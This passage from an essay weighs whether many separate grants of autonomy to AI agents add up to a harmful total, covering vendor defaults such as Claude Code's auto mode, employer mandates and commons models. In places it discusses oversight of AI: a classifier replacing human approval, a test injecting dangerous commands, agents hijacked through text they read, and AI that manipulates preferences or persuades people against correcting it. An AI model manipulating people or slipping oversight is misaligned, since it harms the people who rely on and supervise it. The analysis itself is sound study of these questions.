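| Mobilisation and countermobilisation: people organise for and against AI | Unions strike for protective rules, as American screenwriters did in 2023 | People whose jobs depend on AI companies campaign for wider use |
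| Path dependence and lock-in: early choices constrain later ones | An early rule that a person must sign each return becomes standard practice | Offices build their routines around agents and find it costly to stop |
| Cross-regime divergence: countries adopt AI at different speeds under different institutions | The European Union regulates some uses more strictly | Governments that prefer voluntary rules let firms go ahead |
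| Attachment and reactance: people bond with AI systems, or resist when they feel less free | People who feel managed by an agent refuse to use it | People who grow up with AI companions come to trust them |

The critique gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people near nuclear plants bore the safety risks, and that a backlash in many countries severely limited the technology. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to avoid restricting AI because they would give up growth, but many countries restricted nuclear power even though it was a useful source of energy. However, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and rivalry between states may be strongest there.

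It is harder to show that pushback succeeds. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural protesters attacked threshing machines from 1830, but Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. Kulveit and colleagues would add that a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so workers would have to act early. Jedlička thinks they may be better placed to act early this time, because AI threatens many highly skilled professionals.

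Jedlička also goes too far in saying that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes things worse. They discuss regulation, voting and public opinion, but argue that these may fail. His better point is that they say little about open conflict, beyond assuming that AI-equipped security forces would keep a revolution in check.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that happens because people expect AI to reach a decisive threshold. The break may redirect AI before it gets there, so a prediction that people will lose control could help prevent the loss. But Jedlička gives no probabilities, and he warns that societies may not escape this technological trap just because they escaped earlier ones. The conflicts he has in mind include revolts and revolutions. His paper therefore gives more support to the claim that people will resist than to the claim that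 they will correct the total by ordinary means.

### When separate choices add up to an efficient total

According to the first welfare theorem, separate choices in a market lead to a Pareto efficient outcome if markets are competitive and everything people care about has a price. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

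Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, extends the theorem to economies in which AI systems act for people, and in which people value autonomy of their own. A person's welfare is *W*(*x*, *r*, *s*), where *x* is the goods they have, *r* their rights over their own choices, and *s* the surrounding institutions. A right in *r* might be the right to have a human hear an appeal. The result requires seven conditions:

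1. Before trading starts, it is settled whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does.
2. Every such right that affects welfare has a price, or institutions assign or protect it.
3. Each AI agent pursues what the person it acts for wants, or the cost of any difference enters that person's budget in a way that leads the agent to choose as the person would.
4. Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs, preferences or autonomy without paying for it or facing rules that govern it.
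5. Prices reflect where a product came from, how good it is, who is liable for it and whether the AI behind it does what it should.
6. Nobody is big enough to influence prices, everyone chooses the best they can afford, and the use of AI systems that are mere tools is fixed.
7. Welfare does not jump when goods or rights change slightly, and people can always gain from some small change in the things that have prices.

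The proof starts from the assumption that some other feasible arrangement would leave one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded the better bundle at current prices, or they would already have chosen it. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one, or they could have bought it and spent the difference to make themselves better off. The new arrangement would therefore cost more in total. But in a competitive equilibrium, no feasible arrangement is worth more at current prices than the existing one, so no such improvement can exist.

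Perrier expects conditions 3 and 4 to be the most distinctive failures in an economy with advanced AI. An agent that buys things for its owner may have learned the owner's wishes imperfectly. Perrier shows that, under some technical assumptions, the owner's loss is at most twice the agent's largest error in valuing any option. If the agent never misjudges an option's value by more than £50, the owner loses at most £100, because the agent can overrate what it buys by £50 and underrate the best alternative by £50. This loss should shrink as agents improve, and the owner who bears it has a reason to look for it.

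Manipulation is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes the market will correct itself. A company could sell an AI service cheaply while changing what its customers want, and the customers might never complain, because the new preferences would feel like their own. Condition 5 also looks fragile. If AI can produce convincing working papers for any set of accounts, clients can't tell whether anyone has checked a return. A firm that does check then can't charge more for it, and may stop checking. Condition 6 is doubtful wherever a few companies supply most of the leading models.

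If a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, but the outcome may still be efficient, and in some experiments one person's delegation has made others better off. Perrier also notes that a corrective price or rule could restore condition 4. Even if every condition held, the theorem would compare only arrangements under the same institutions. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the institutions will change, so the theorem cannot settle their dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor. An efficient outcome can also be unfair. An economy in which a few people own nearly everything is efficient if nobody can help the rest without making the owners worse off.

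### Evidence that would count against this view

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions whose failure would count against their view. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters more for the total, because AI that could reliably persuade voters and officials might stop them from wanting to correct it. A fair test would have to leave the persuaded person really worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an earlier experiment in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

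Rapid adoption of AI in consequential work would also be evidence against their view, especially where regulation did not require caution. They had seen no such case when they wrote in April 2025, and they called the adoption rate of new AI applications a key figure to watch.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about jobs would fail if firms automated the control as well as the work. Claude Code's auto mode is a small example, because an AI classifier reviews actions that the programmer used to approve. Narayanan and Kapoor include AI judges among their methods of control, so they might regard this as good practice. But if it became common, agents could be closely supervised with few people employed to supervise them.

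The claim that people can correct the total depends most on what they do after something goes wrong. Some firms have taken work back from AI, which supports the claim. It would be weaker if well-documented harms went years without an effective response even though most people wanted change, especially if this happened in countries with very different institutions. Social media may be an example, though researchers still dispute how much harm it has done.

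## The view that a few companies and employers do choose the total

People who hold a third view reject the premise, shared by the first two, that nobody decides the total. They argue that most users keep the default settings, that a few AI developers choose those settings, and that many workers delegate because their employer tells them to. If so, millions of grants of autonomy result from far fewer decisions, made by executives and product managers whom the public could identify.

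Suppose all ten of the town's accounting firms buy their agent from one vendor, and the vendor's next update makes the agent file tax returns without asking unless a partner objects. The firms' thresholds for delegating would then matter much less than the vendor's decision.

### Whether users keep the default

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from pensions. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, instead of requiring them to sign up. Employees remained free to join or leave, but participation rose from about half to 86%. Many also kept the savings rate and fund the company had picked.

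Many Claude Code users, by contrast, abandoned the default, which in early 2026 was manual approval of each action. Anthropic reports that by June, 62% of users had at some point either turned off nearly all the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

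The difference probably arises because a pension default never interrupts anyone, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a programmer many times a day, each time reminding them that another setting exists. Auto mode is closer to the pension plan, since someone who starts in it sees few prompts and may never think about the setting. The first step of the argument may therefore be weak for cautious defaults and strong for permissive ones. If so, a vendor's decision to loosen a default matters more than its earlier decision to keep it tight. Anthropic published its figures a week before the change, so they can't show how many people stayed with the new setting.

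### How auto mode became the default

When Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026, it called the existing default "purposefully conservative". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented the new mode as a middle path between approving every action and having no checks, and recommended using it only in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage. It began as a preview for team subscriptions, and an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. It became generally available in July and the default a month later, less than five months after its introduction, so anyone who didn't want it then had to opt out.

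Under the new default, the user hears about an action mainly when the agent asks for approval or when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computing, which removed a small financial reason to avoid it. Users who had chosen another default might see one message asking if they wanted to switch. On October 22 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, extending the change beyond programmers.

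One of Anthropic's two reasons was that the agent can work for hours without waiting for anyone. The company says that among team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users submit about 25% more code changes. The people who chose the mode may have been more productive anyway.

The other reason was safety, and Anthropic's main evidence for it is an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

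The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they probably took less care than a programmer whose company could lose its database. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the classifier might well do better than most people would in their real jobs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely stopped attackers from hijacking the agent through text it reads.

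Anthropic compared auto mode with its existing permission prompts, but it could also have asked users to make fewer and larger decisions, much as Mitchell recommends with her "strategic friction". Its own figures suggest that users would engage with such decisions. They approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but people evidently do engage when the question is worth their time. Because Anthropic had such options, its case supports the view that somebody chose the total.

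### Other developers

Anthropic's competitors have moved in the same direction, but the available accounts don't clearly show another developer making the same change of default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option OpenAI introduced in April 2026 that replaces most of a user's approvals with review by a second agent. That spring, GitHub (2026) described a public preview of Autopilot, a setting for its Copilot agent in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Under Autopilot, the agent approves its own actions and works until the task is complete.

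Techzine later reported that a new version of the editor "enables Autopilot by default for all users". This probably means only that every user can now select Autopilot, although it sounds like Anthropic's change. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that new sessions start at the level the user has configured, and that an organisation can set a different one for its staff.

Vendors also make such choices about new features. One Anthropic feature lets users hand Claude a stream of related work in a single conversation. According to the company's *Release notes*, it starts turning on by default for eligible team organisations on December 9, 2026, unless an account owner chooses to keep it off. Anthropic and the owner make the decision, and the employees who will use the feature have no formal part in it.

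### When the employer decides

Employers can set the total more directly than vendors can. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Shopify's management called effective use of AI a fundamental expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Shopify and Coinbase cases before examining a third in detail, at an unnamed mid-sized software company.

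In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was the number of pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes, merged into the product per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use.

He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, rather than comparing users with non-users, because early users had been far more productive to begin with. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If everyone at the company had started splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, the subtraction would have removed that effect.

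The company roughly reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the email went out. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and continued to rise as they used it more. In He and colleagues' main estimate, AI use had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 by the end, and company-wide trends accounted for the rest of the increase. The size of the effect is uncertain, since their estimates of the average gain after adoption range from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method.

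Over the same period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90%. Review became the bottleneck, as the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share checked by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reversals of earlier changes did not become more common, so quality had not obviously fallen sharply, but He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects.

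The technology officer and the developers each made part of the decision. The officer set the target, and most of the developers who took up Claude Code did so in the wave that followed. But the developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, and the gains followed those choices more closely than the date of the email. In the main sample of 564 developers, 113 never adopted the tools, though some of them may have left before the tools arrived. Those who stayed and didn't use AI had the same target as everyone else, so they had to try to double their output by hand.

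The mandate may have had more influence than the small change at the date of the email suggests, because it could have persuaded people to start. He and colleagues treat the mandate as a catalyst and do not estimate its separate effect, since they cannot distinguish that effect from those of other changes across the company that month. A comparison with similar companies that set no target would help show how much of the delegation the officer caused.

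### Choice and drift

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the broadest theoretical case for this view in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that a technology can usually develop in several directions, such as replacing workers or making them more useful. The direction it takes depends on who has the power to decide and what those people imagine progress to be. The rest of society tends to share in the gains only when it has enough power of its own, through elections, unions or other organisations, to influence the choice.

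Powerful people can choose badly even when they act in good faith. One of Acemoglu and Johnson's main examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the former diplomat who oversaw the building of the Suez Canal. Suez had needed no locks, and his success there made him persuasive when he proposed another canal without locks across Panama. Panama's terrain and climate were very different. Around 20,000 people died, mostly of disease, and the company went bankrupt.

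Auto mode's designers also had their own success to generalise from. Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default* reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that he and his team had used the mode exclusively for many months and couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts. They are expert users of a product they know intimately, so their experience is a poor guide to what suits a hospital's payroll department. However, Anthropic did more than de Lesseps to check whether its success would generalise, since it tested the mode on outsiders and hired other companies to attack it. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

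The political theorist Langdon Winner described something closer to the opposite process, which he called technological drift, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). People develop and apply many technologies, each with only a few considerations in mind, and these technologies interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. An executive might then make many real decisions and still spend most of the time adjusting to conditions that other people's decisions had created.

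Winner did not think drift explained everything. In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", he retold the story of Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago, which installed new moulding machines in the 1880s. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory gave them up after three years. By then they had served their purpose of breaking the skilled workers' union.

Choice and drift can both be present in one company. In an email, the technology officer in He and colleagues' study asked for twice as many pull requests but set no goal for how much of the code people should still read. The measure of success did not reflect the drop in human reading. When the reviewers could no longer keep up, the company turned to AI reviewers and eventually to automatic approval. Somebody decided on each of these steps, but the large fall in human review seems to have been a by-product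 of the request for more pull requests.

### A rule is not a total

Anthropic likewise chose only part of what resulted from its decision. It set a rule for new sessions, but it did not decide how many people would open one, what they would ask for or how long they would leave the agent running. Anthropic says the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The agent's share of the world's programming presumably grew a good deal in those weeks, although the default was still manual approval.

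A defender of the third view could reply that central banks also set a rule and leave the quantity to others. A central bank doesn't approve mortgages, but people reasonably hold it responsible for how much borrowing its interest rate leads to, because it watches the figures and can change the rate. The comparison fits a single product quite well, since Anthropic studied its users' habits before it changed the default and can change it again. It fits the society-wide total less well, because no company can see how much autonomy its rivals' customers grant, and none has the job of keeping the total at any particular level.

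Competition also narrows a vendor's choice, for the reasons that Kulveit and colleagues give. If Anthropic had kept asking about every command, more users might have turned off the checks or moved to a rival. But the product doubled its users in about six weeks with a cautious default, so the default was hardly threatening its survival. Competition may have limited how long Anthropic could keep asking, but the company was still free to decide what would replace the prompts and how much notice to give. It gave individual subscribers a week and gave large organisations longer so that their administrators could review the change.

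Some of the decisions behind the total were therefore clearly deliberate. The technology officer and Anthropic each intended a change, and each could have decided otherwise alone. But as far as the evidence shows, nobody intended the sum of all such decisions across companies that do not coordinate. How much one vendor could change that sum by itself depends on its share of the total and on whether its customers would accept a stricter setting or go elsewhere.

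Even if a few companies and employers do choose the total, the complaint that nobody asked the people concerned still mostly holds. A programmer can change the setting back, and an employee may be able to argue with a manager, but a client whose tax return an agent files or a patient whose records it retrieves has no setting to change. For them, it makes little practical difference whether a few companies chose the total or nobody did.

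If the third view is even partly right, a government that wanted people to approve more of what agents do could start by changing a few vendors' defaults and would not have to persuade millions of users one at a time. Dependence would still need other remedies.

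## Whether one person's delegation harms others

If a firm has an agent file a client's tax return, the agent is as accurate as the bookkeeper was, and the firm lowers its fees, the client gains from a decision they may have had no say in. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who did not make the decision. With so many grants of autonomy, some must harm outsiders and others must help them, so a single example of either is weak evidence about the total. Someone who says that separate grants add up to a bad total has to show that at least some of them harm other people more than they benefit the people who make them.

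If one person's delegation harms others, everyone can act sensibly and all can still end up worse off than they might have been, which is a commons problem. Preventing delegation that doesn't harm others would do more harm than good, even if nobody had planned the total. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a mathematical treatment of commons problems in labour markets and AI governance, sets out the conditions formally. Each person's choice must affect the others, each person must gain by taking more, whatever the others do, everyone must prefer the outcome in which all hold back, and restraint must be hard to enforce. The paper concludes that there is no tragedy if universal restraint would not leave everyone better off.

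### Hardin's pasture and a thousand delegators

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, gave the problem its usual name. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything he earns from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing. So each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. A herdsman can see the grass failing and still correctly conclude that his own restraint would save almost none of it. Hardin assumed that nobody managed the pasture, but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many communities that managed theirs.

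This example applies the same arithmetic to delegation, with invented numbers. In a community of 1,000 people, each person who delegates gains 10. When *n* people delegate, everyone in the community, including those who don't delegate, bears a harm of 0.00001*n*². The harm grows faster than the number of delegators, from 0.1 per person when 100 people delegate to 10 per person when all 1,000 do.

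| People who delegate | Total gain | Total harm | Net gain | Harm that the last delegator adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | about 2 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | about 20 |

The thousandth person gains 10 by delegating and adds only 0.02 to their own harm, so they delegate, and they would do so however many others already had. But their delegation adds the same 0.02 to the harm of each of the 1,000 people, about 20 in total, which is twice what they gain. When all 1,000 delegate, the total net gain is zero. If only 500 had delegated, it would have been 2,500, the maximum, because each delegator after that adds more harm than gain.

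Stopping at 500 people, though, would leave each person who delegated 7.50 ahead and each of the 500 who held back 2.50 behind. The community could avoid this if everyone delegated half of their work. Each person would then be 2.50 ahead, assuming that gains and harms depend only on the amount of work delegated.

Now suppose the harm is a tenth as large, or 0.000001*n*² for each person. All 1,000 still delegate, and this time they should. Their gains come to 10,000 and the harm to 1,000, and the last delegator gains 10 while adding about 2 to everyone's harm combined. People are still harmed and might still complain, but there is no longer a commons problem. Halving the original harm would have been enough to remove it. So the existence of side effects doesn't by itself show that delegation creates a commons problem. That depends on their size, which nobody appears to have measured for society's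 total delegation.

Business lost to a competitor doesn't belong in the calculation of harm. If a firm's agent lets it charge less and a rival loses clients as a result, the rival is worse off, but the clients pay lower fees. Economists normally treat such losses as transfers. Otherwise, any business that drew customers from a competitor would count as creating a commons problem.

### What the shared resource would be

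AI agents sometimes compete for a shared resource as tangible as the pasture in Hardin's tragedy of the commons. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), which cites Hardin, gives the example of reservation algorithms that make phantom bookings. If an agent holds tables at five restaurants until its owner decides where to eat, the owner benefits but four tables sit empty. This damage is easy to see, and restaurants can respond by charging a deposit. Delegation as a whole might do more serious damage to three other shared resources: consumer spending, security, and people's capacity to check what AI does.

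The ability to check agents' work depends on training. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) describes employers who cut entry-level jobs because they expect to hire experienced people later. In the town of ten accounting firms, the first firm to stop taking trainees can recruit from the other nine. If all ten stop, then years later the town will have nobody who can tell when an agent's tax return is wrong, because people there learned to spot errors by preparing returns themselves. The paper adds that a reserve of experts is worth most in a crisis, and that no market makes everyone who would benefit from the reserve help pay for it.

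A shortage of accountants should correct some of this by raising their pay, which attracts students. But the correction is slow, and a firm that pays to train an accountant can't stop a competitor from hiring her. This case looks more like Hardin's pasture than the other candidates do.

Security is a weaker case, because a firm has its own reasons to be careful. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. Wider deployment makes a breach more likely and more damaging. More capable AI is more productive, but a breach does more damage if the company also gives the AI broader access to data and systems. The company may therefore deploy AI less widely as it improves. In Choi's equations, if the severity of losses and the organisation's readiness for AI are both 4, raising the AI's capability from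 1 to 2 reduces the most profitable level of deployment from 2 to about 1.3.

The commons part of the problem is the damage to outsiders, such as customers whose records leak or suppliers whose systems the attacker reaches next. Choi finds that counting these losses widens the range of conditions in which companies should deploy less AI as it improves. All of this assumes that companies give capable systems more access than their controls can contain, which they often seem to do. In a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. A company that limited each agent to the files it needed would remove much of the danger to itself and to others.

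### Customers that every firm needs

Three theoretical models from 2026 describe how separate decisions to delegate could leave everyone worse off. In the first, the shared resource is consumer spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models several identical firms that sell to the same public, so one firm's workers are other firms' customers. Each firm decides what share of its tasks to hand to AI, and each task it hands over puts one worker out of a job. The firm keeps all the savings in wages. It bears only a small part of the sales lost when the dismissed worker spends less, because that loss is spread equally across all the firms.

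Suppose a firm can save £70 by automating a task that costs £100 in wages and £30 with AI. The dismissed worker recovers £30 of the lost wage from a new job or benefits. The worker would have spent half of the remaining £70 on what the firm and its rivals sell, so their combined sales fall by £35. These proportions are Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration. If ten firms share that loss equally, the one that automates loses £3.50 of sales and its nine rivals lose £31.50 between them.

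Suppose the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work rises evenly from nothing for the easiest task to £100 for the hardest. A firm looking after its own profit would automate 66.5% of its tasks, stopping when the next one would cost £66.50 to fit. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full £35 of lost sales and stop at 35%. Every task between those two points meets the test for a commons problem, because automating it brings the firm less than the £31.50 it costs the others. Averaged over all tasks, deciding separately raises each firm's profit by about £1.20 per task, compared with about £6.10 if the firms decided together.

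In general, if *S* is the saving per task, *D* the sales lost per task, *N* the number of firms and *F* the rate at which tasks become harder to automate, then

share that firms automate = (*S* − *D*/*N*)/*F*

share that maximises their combined profit = (*S* − *D*)/*F*

The difference between the two is *D*(1 − 1/*N*)/*F*. It is zero for a monopolist, who bears all the lost sales, and grows with the number of competitors. A firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so although all ten can see the result coming, each still does better by going ahead. Workers lose wages and owners lose profits, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the result waste rather than a transfer from one group to the other.

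This result depends on the assumption that the firms don't recover the money dismissed workers stop spending. In the basic version of the model, the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the goods these firms sell. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits on these goods, or let wages fall, the excess automation usually shrinks but remains. It would disappear if dismissed workers found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, and if the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. Past waves of displacement caused large, lasting losses of earnings, so it would be unusual for new jobs to fully replace workers' lost pay.

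Owners who don't spend their profits on groceries may buy other things or save the money, and lower interest rates may then turn the savings into investment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that mass-market firms can't quickly switch to luxuries, and that rate cuts can't make up for lost spending when rates are already close to zero or when the loss of income is permanent. Their reply is more convincing for a deep slump than for an ordinary year.

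The share of income that workers spend on their own industry's products also matters. Households might well spend half their income on mass-market goods as a whole, but bookkeepers spend almost nothing on accountancy. If the town's ten firms dismissed all their bookkeepers, shops and landlords would notice the missing money long before the firms did. The shared resource would then be spending across the whole economy, where money lost by one business most likely turns up at another.

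The excess also disappears if AI becomes so cheap and easy to install that automating everything would maximise the firms' combined profit. Workers would be no better off, but the problem would then be how to share the proceeds. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may so far be too small to detect. Employers in the United States announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and gave AI as a reason for roughly 55,000 of them. The harm in this model comes from replacing paid workers, and a programmer who turns on auto mode doesn't dismiss anyone.

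### Skill as a shared resource

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, a paper marked as preliminary, presents a model in which people use up their own skill and, with it, some of everyone else's protection against AI errors. Each person has a stock of skill, *k*, which is what they can reason out and check without AI. They also have a stock of debt, *b*, made up of work they produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct themselves. From one period to the next, the two change as follows (the letter *g* replaces one of Meng's symbols):

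new *k* = (1 − *δ*)*k* + *g*(1 − *a*) + *νx*

new *b* = (1 + *r*)*b* + *d*(*a*) − *ρx*

Here *a* is the share of difficult steps that the person hands to AI, and *x* is deliberate practice, such as working through a tax return by hand. Skill fades at the rate *δ*, and people rebuild it by doing some of the thinking themselves (the term *g*(1 − *a*)) and by practising. Debt grows at the rate *r*, because existing gaps in understanding make new ones harder to notice. Handing more steps to AI adds *d*(*a*) to the debt, and practice reduces it. The constants *ν* and *ρ* set how well practice works. In Meng's simulation, skill fades by 4% a period and debt grows by 10%, so if an accountant never practised, their existing debt would double in a little over seven periods even if they added nothing to it.

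The accountant's output is her skill multiplied by an immediate boost from AI. The debt reduces her output only when the AI fails or a case comes up that it can't handle, so nobody sees the debt before then. In the model, people judge the risk of failure by how often failures have happened, so each year without one makes them less worried, and they delegate more. Some debt is sensible, as it is with money, but Meng argues that people take on more than is good for society because each person ignores three effects on others.

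One person's delegation can harm others in three ways. First, shared reliance on AI raises the chance of a failure that affects everyone at once, though any single person contributes almost nothing to it. Second, people who can spot AI errors protect others as well as themselves, and they train the next generation, so when one accountant's skill fades, her colleagues lose a little too. Third, employers compare competing workers with the average, so everyone who produces more with AI raises the average that the others have to reach.

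Much of the conclusion that people rely on AI too much follows almost directly from Meng's assumptions that society values a person's skill more highly than that person does and that AI systems tend to fail together. The effect of competition is the least secure of the three, because the model penalises nobody when everyone keeps up with the average, and Meng works out each person's choice as if the penalty did not exist. The proof that debt keeps growing relative to skill also leaves out practice, even though people in the model do practise, so it works only if practice is too weak to matter. Meng acknowledges that people who understood how the risk builds up would not necessarily relax during quiet years.

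The most important assumption is that AI does the thinking in the person's place. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, shows why with a related model in which people stay able to handle unfamiliar problems by searching and experimenting. In that model, users adopt too much AI if it replaces this search and they value keeping the ability less than society does. If the AI instead encourages people to search, for example by asking the accountant for her own diagnosis before showing its answer, using more AI strengthens the ability. Researchers have measured some loss of skill among people who use AI, but neither model estimates the size of the loss, which Meng calls an open question.

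### Work that nobody checks

Hila's model, which supplied the formula for lock-in, also describes how a person stops checking an AI's answers. At one end of its range, users challenge the answers and accept them only when they can justify them themselves. In between, users develop ideas jointly with the AI, audit its output before using it, or check only when the stakes are high. At the other end, they accept answers by default. People move along this range as they gain or lose trust, notice errors, and feel the effort of checking.

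Someone who wants to understand a subject may delegate more as trust grows and pull back after finding mistakes, but someone who mainly wants to produce a lot tends to trust early. Errors are hard to notice in fluent answers, so this second person finds few and keeps accepting the answers.

Hila describes three ways of scaling up from individuals to a population. People may form their habits without communicating, so that the total is the sum of those habits. They may take signals from those around them, as when a junior accountant sees that nobody senior reads the working papers any more. Or institutions may set norms, such as a rule that a named person must verify each return. Hila argues that where neither communication nor institutions provide a safeguard, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does, yet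 both would prefer that neither did. Two accountants who build on each other's working papers are in this position if each saves an afternoon by not checking, but both end up relying on figures that no one has read when they both skip the check.

This result depends on unchecked errors reaching other people. If a traveller's agent books the wrong train, the traveller misses the connection and has good reason to check next time. But the accountant's error may affect a client's accounts, a bank's lending decision and an investor's forecast before anyone discovers it, and by then it may be impossible to trace.

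It also matters whether the people will deal with each other again. Hila cites Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. A strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, did well. Two accountants in the same office can behave like this because each will eventually discover figures the other left unread, but strangers who publish AI-written text online cannot.

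The lock-in that Hila describes may not always be a prisoner's dilemma. If people give up checking only because most others already have, nobody wants to be the first to stop, and they could all keep checking if each were reassured that the rest would too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, reassurance achieves nothing, because each player gains by skipping the check even when certain that the other will do it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas draw the same distinction and place their firms firmly in a true prisoner's dilemma.

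All three theoretical models show that sensible people could delegate too much under certain conditions, but they don't test whether those conditions hold.

### Experiments in which delegation helped other people

The experimental evidence so far suggests the opposite. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, and only that player knew what each colour was worth to them. Players took turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two each decided in private whether to accept. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. After nine turns, the players kept whatever value they had gained.

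Every participant played three games in random order, each with a different kind of AI help. On each turn, players could use the help or act alone. An "Advisor" suggested a move that the player could accept or reject. A "Coach" commented on a move the player had drafted. A "Delegate" made the move for the player. All three used the same AI model, a version of Google's Gemini, which did better than human traders in games played entirely by agents.

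Players liked the Advisor best (44%) and the Delegate much less (19%), but only making the Delegate available clearly raised a group's combined gains. The AI's proposals created more value than human ones in every version of the game. With the Advisor and the Coach, however, people altered, overruled or ignored those proposals and drifted back towards the cautious trades they would have made anyway, whereas delegating removed the step at which they could do so.

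The result most relevant to the test is that counterparts who had no help gained 21.6% more when someone used the Delegate. Delegation could have harmed other players, because each completed trade changes which trades remain possible for everyone, including the third player. But the agents proposed better deals instead of taking more from the people they traded with, and some of the benefit went to whoever accepted. The externality was positive, so people delegated too little, measured by money in the game.

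Some of this generosity comes from the rules of the game. Players could refuse a bad trade, whereas a bookkeeper can't refuse to be dismissed. The game also lasted only nine turns, which is too short for skills to fade. Players who preferred the Advisor may have reasonably given up a little money to keep making their own decisions, and Perrier counts that control as part of welfare. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds outside this game.

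Other experiments put people in a commons problem called a collective-risk dilemma. Each member of a group decides every round how much of their own money to pay into a common fund. If the fund falls short of a target, everyone risks losing what they kept, but each would like the others to pay. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) compares people who played for themselves with people who chose or customised an artificial agent to play for them. Groups that chose their agents reached the target 87% of the time and groups that customised them 87.5%, both more often than groups of people playing for themselves.

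Choosing an agent seems to have made people think about the group. Most said they had cared more about the group succeeding than about maximising their own earnings. Still, most said they would rather play the game themselves than delegate again. The paper suggests that they blamed the agents for failures.

A later theoretical model suggests a reason for the success that doesn't rely on goodwill. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024), a Center for Human-Compatible AI paper by the computer scientist Inês Terrucha and three colleagues, compares two kinds of mistake. People who play directly may slip in any round and contribute less than they intended. People who delegate may choose the wrong agent, but the agent then carries out its strategy without error. For a wide range of error rates, groups that delegate avoid disaster more often, because following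 a poor strategy reliably turns out better than repeatedly failing to follow a good one.

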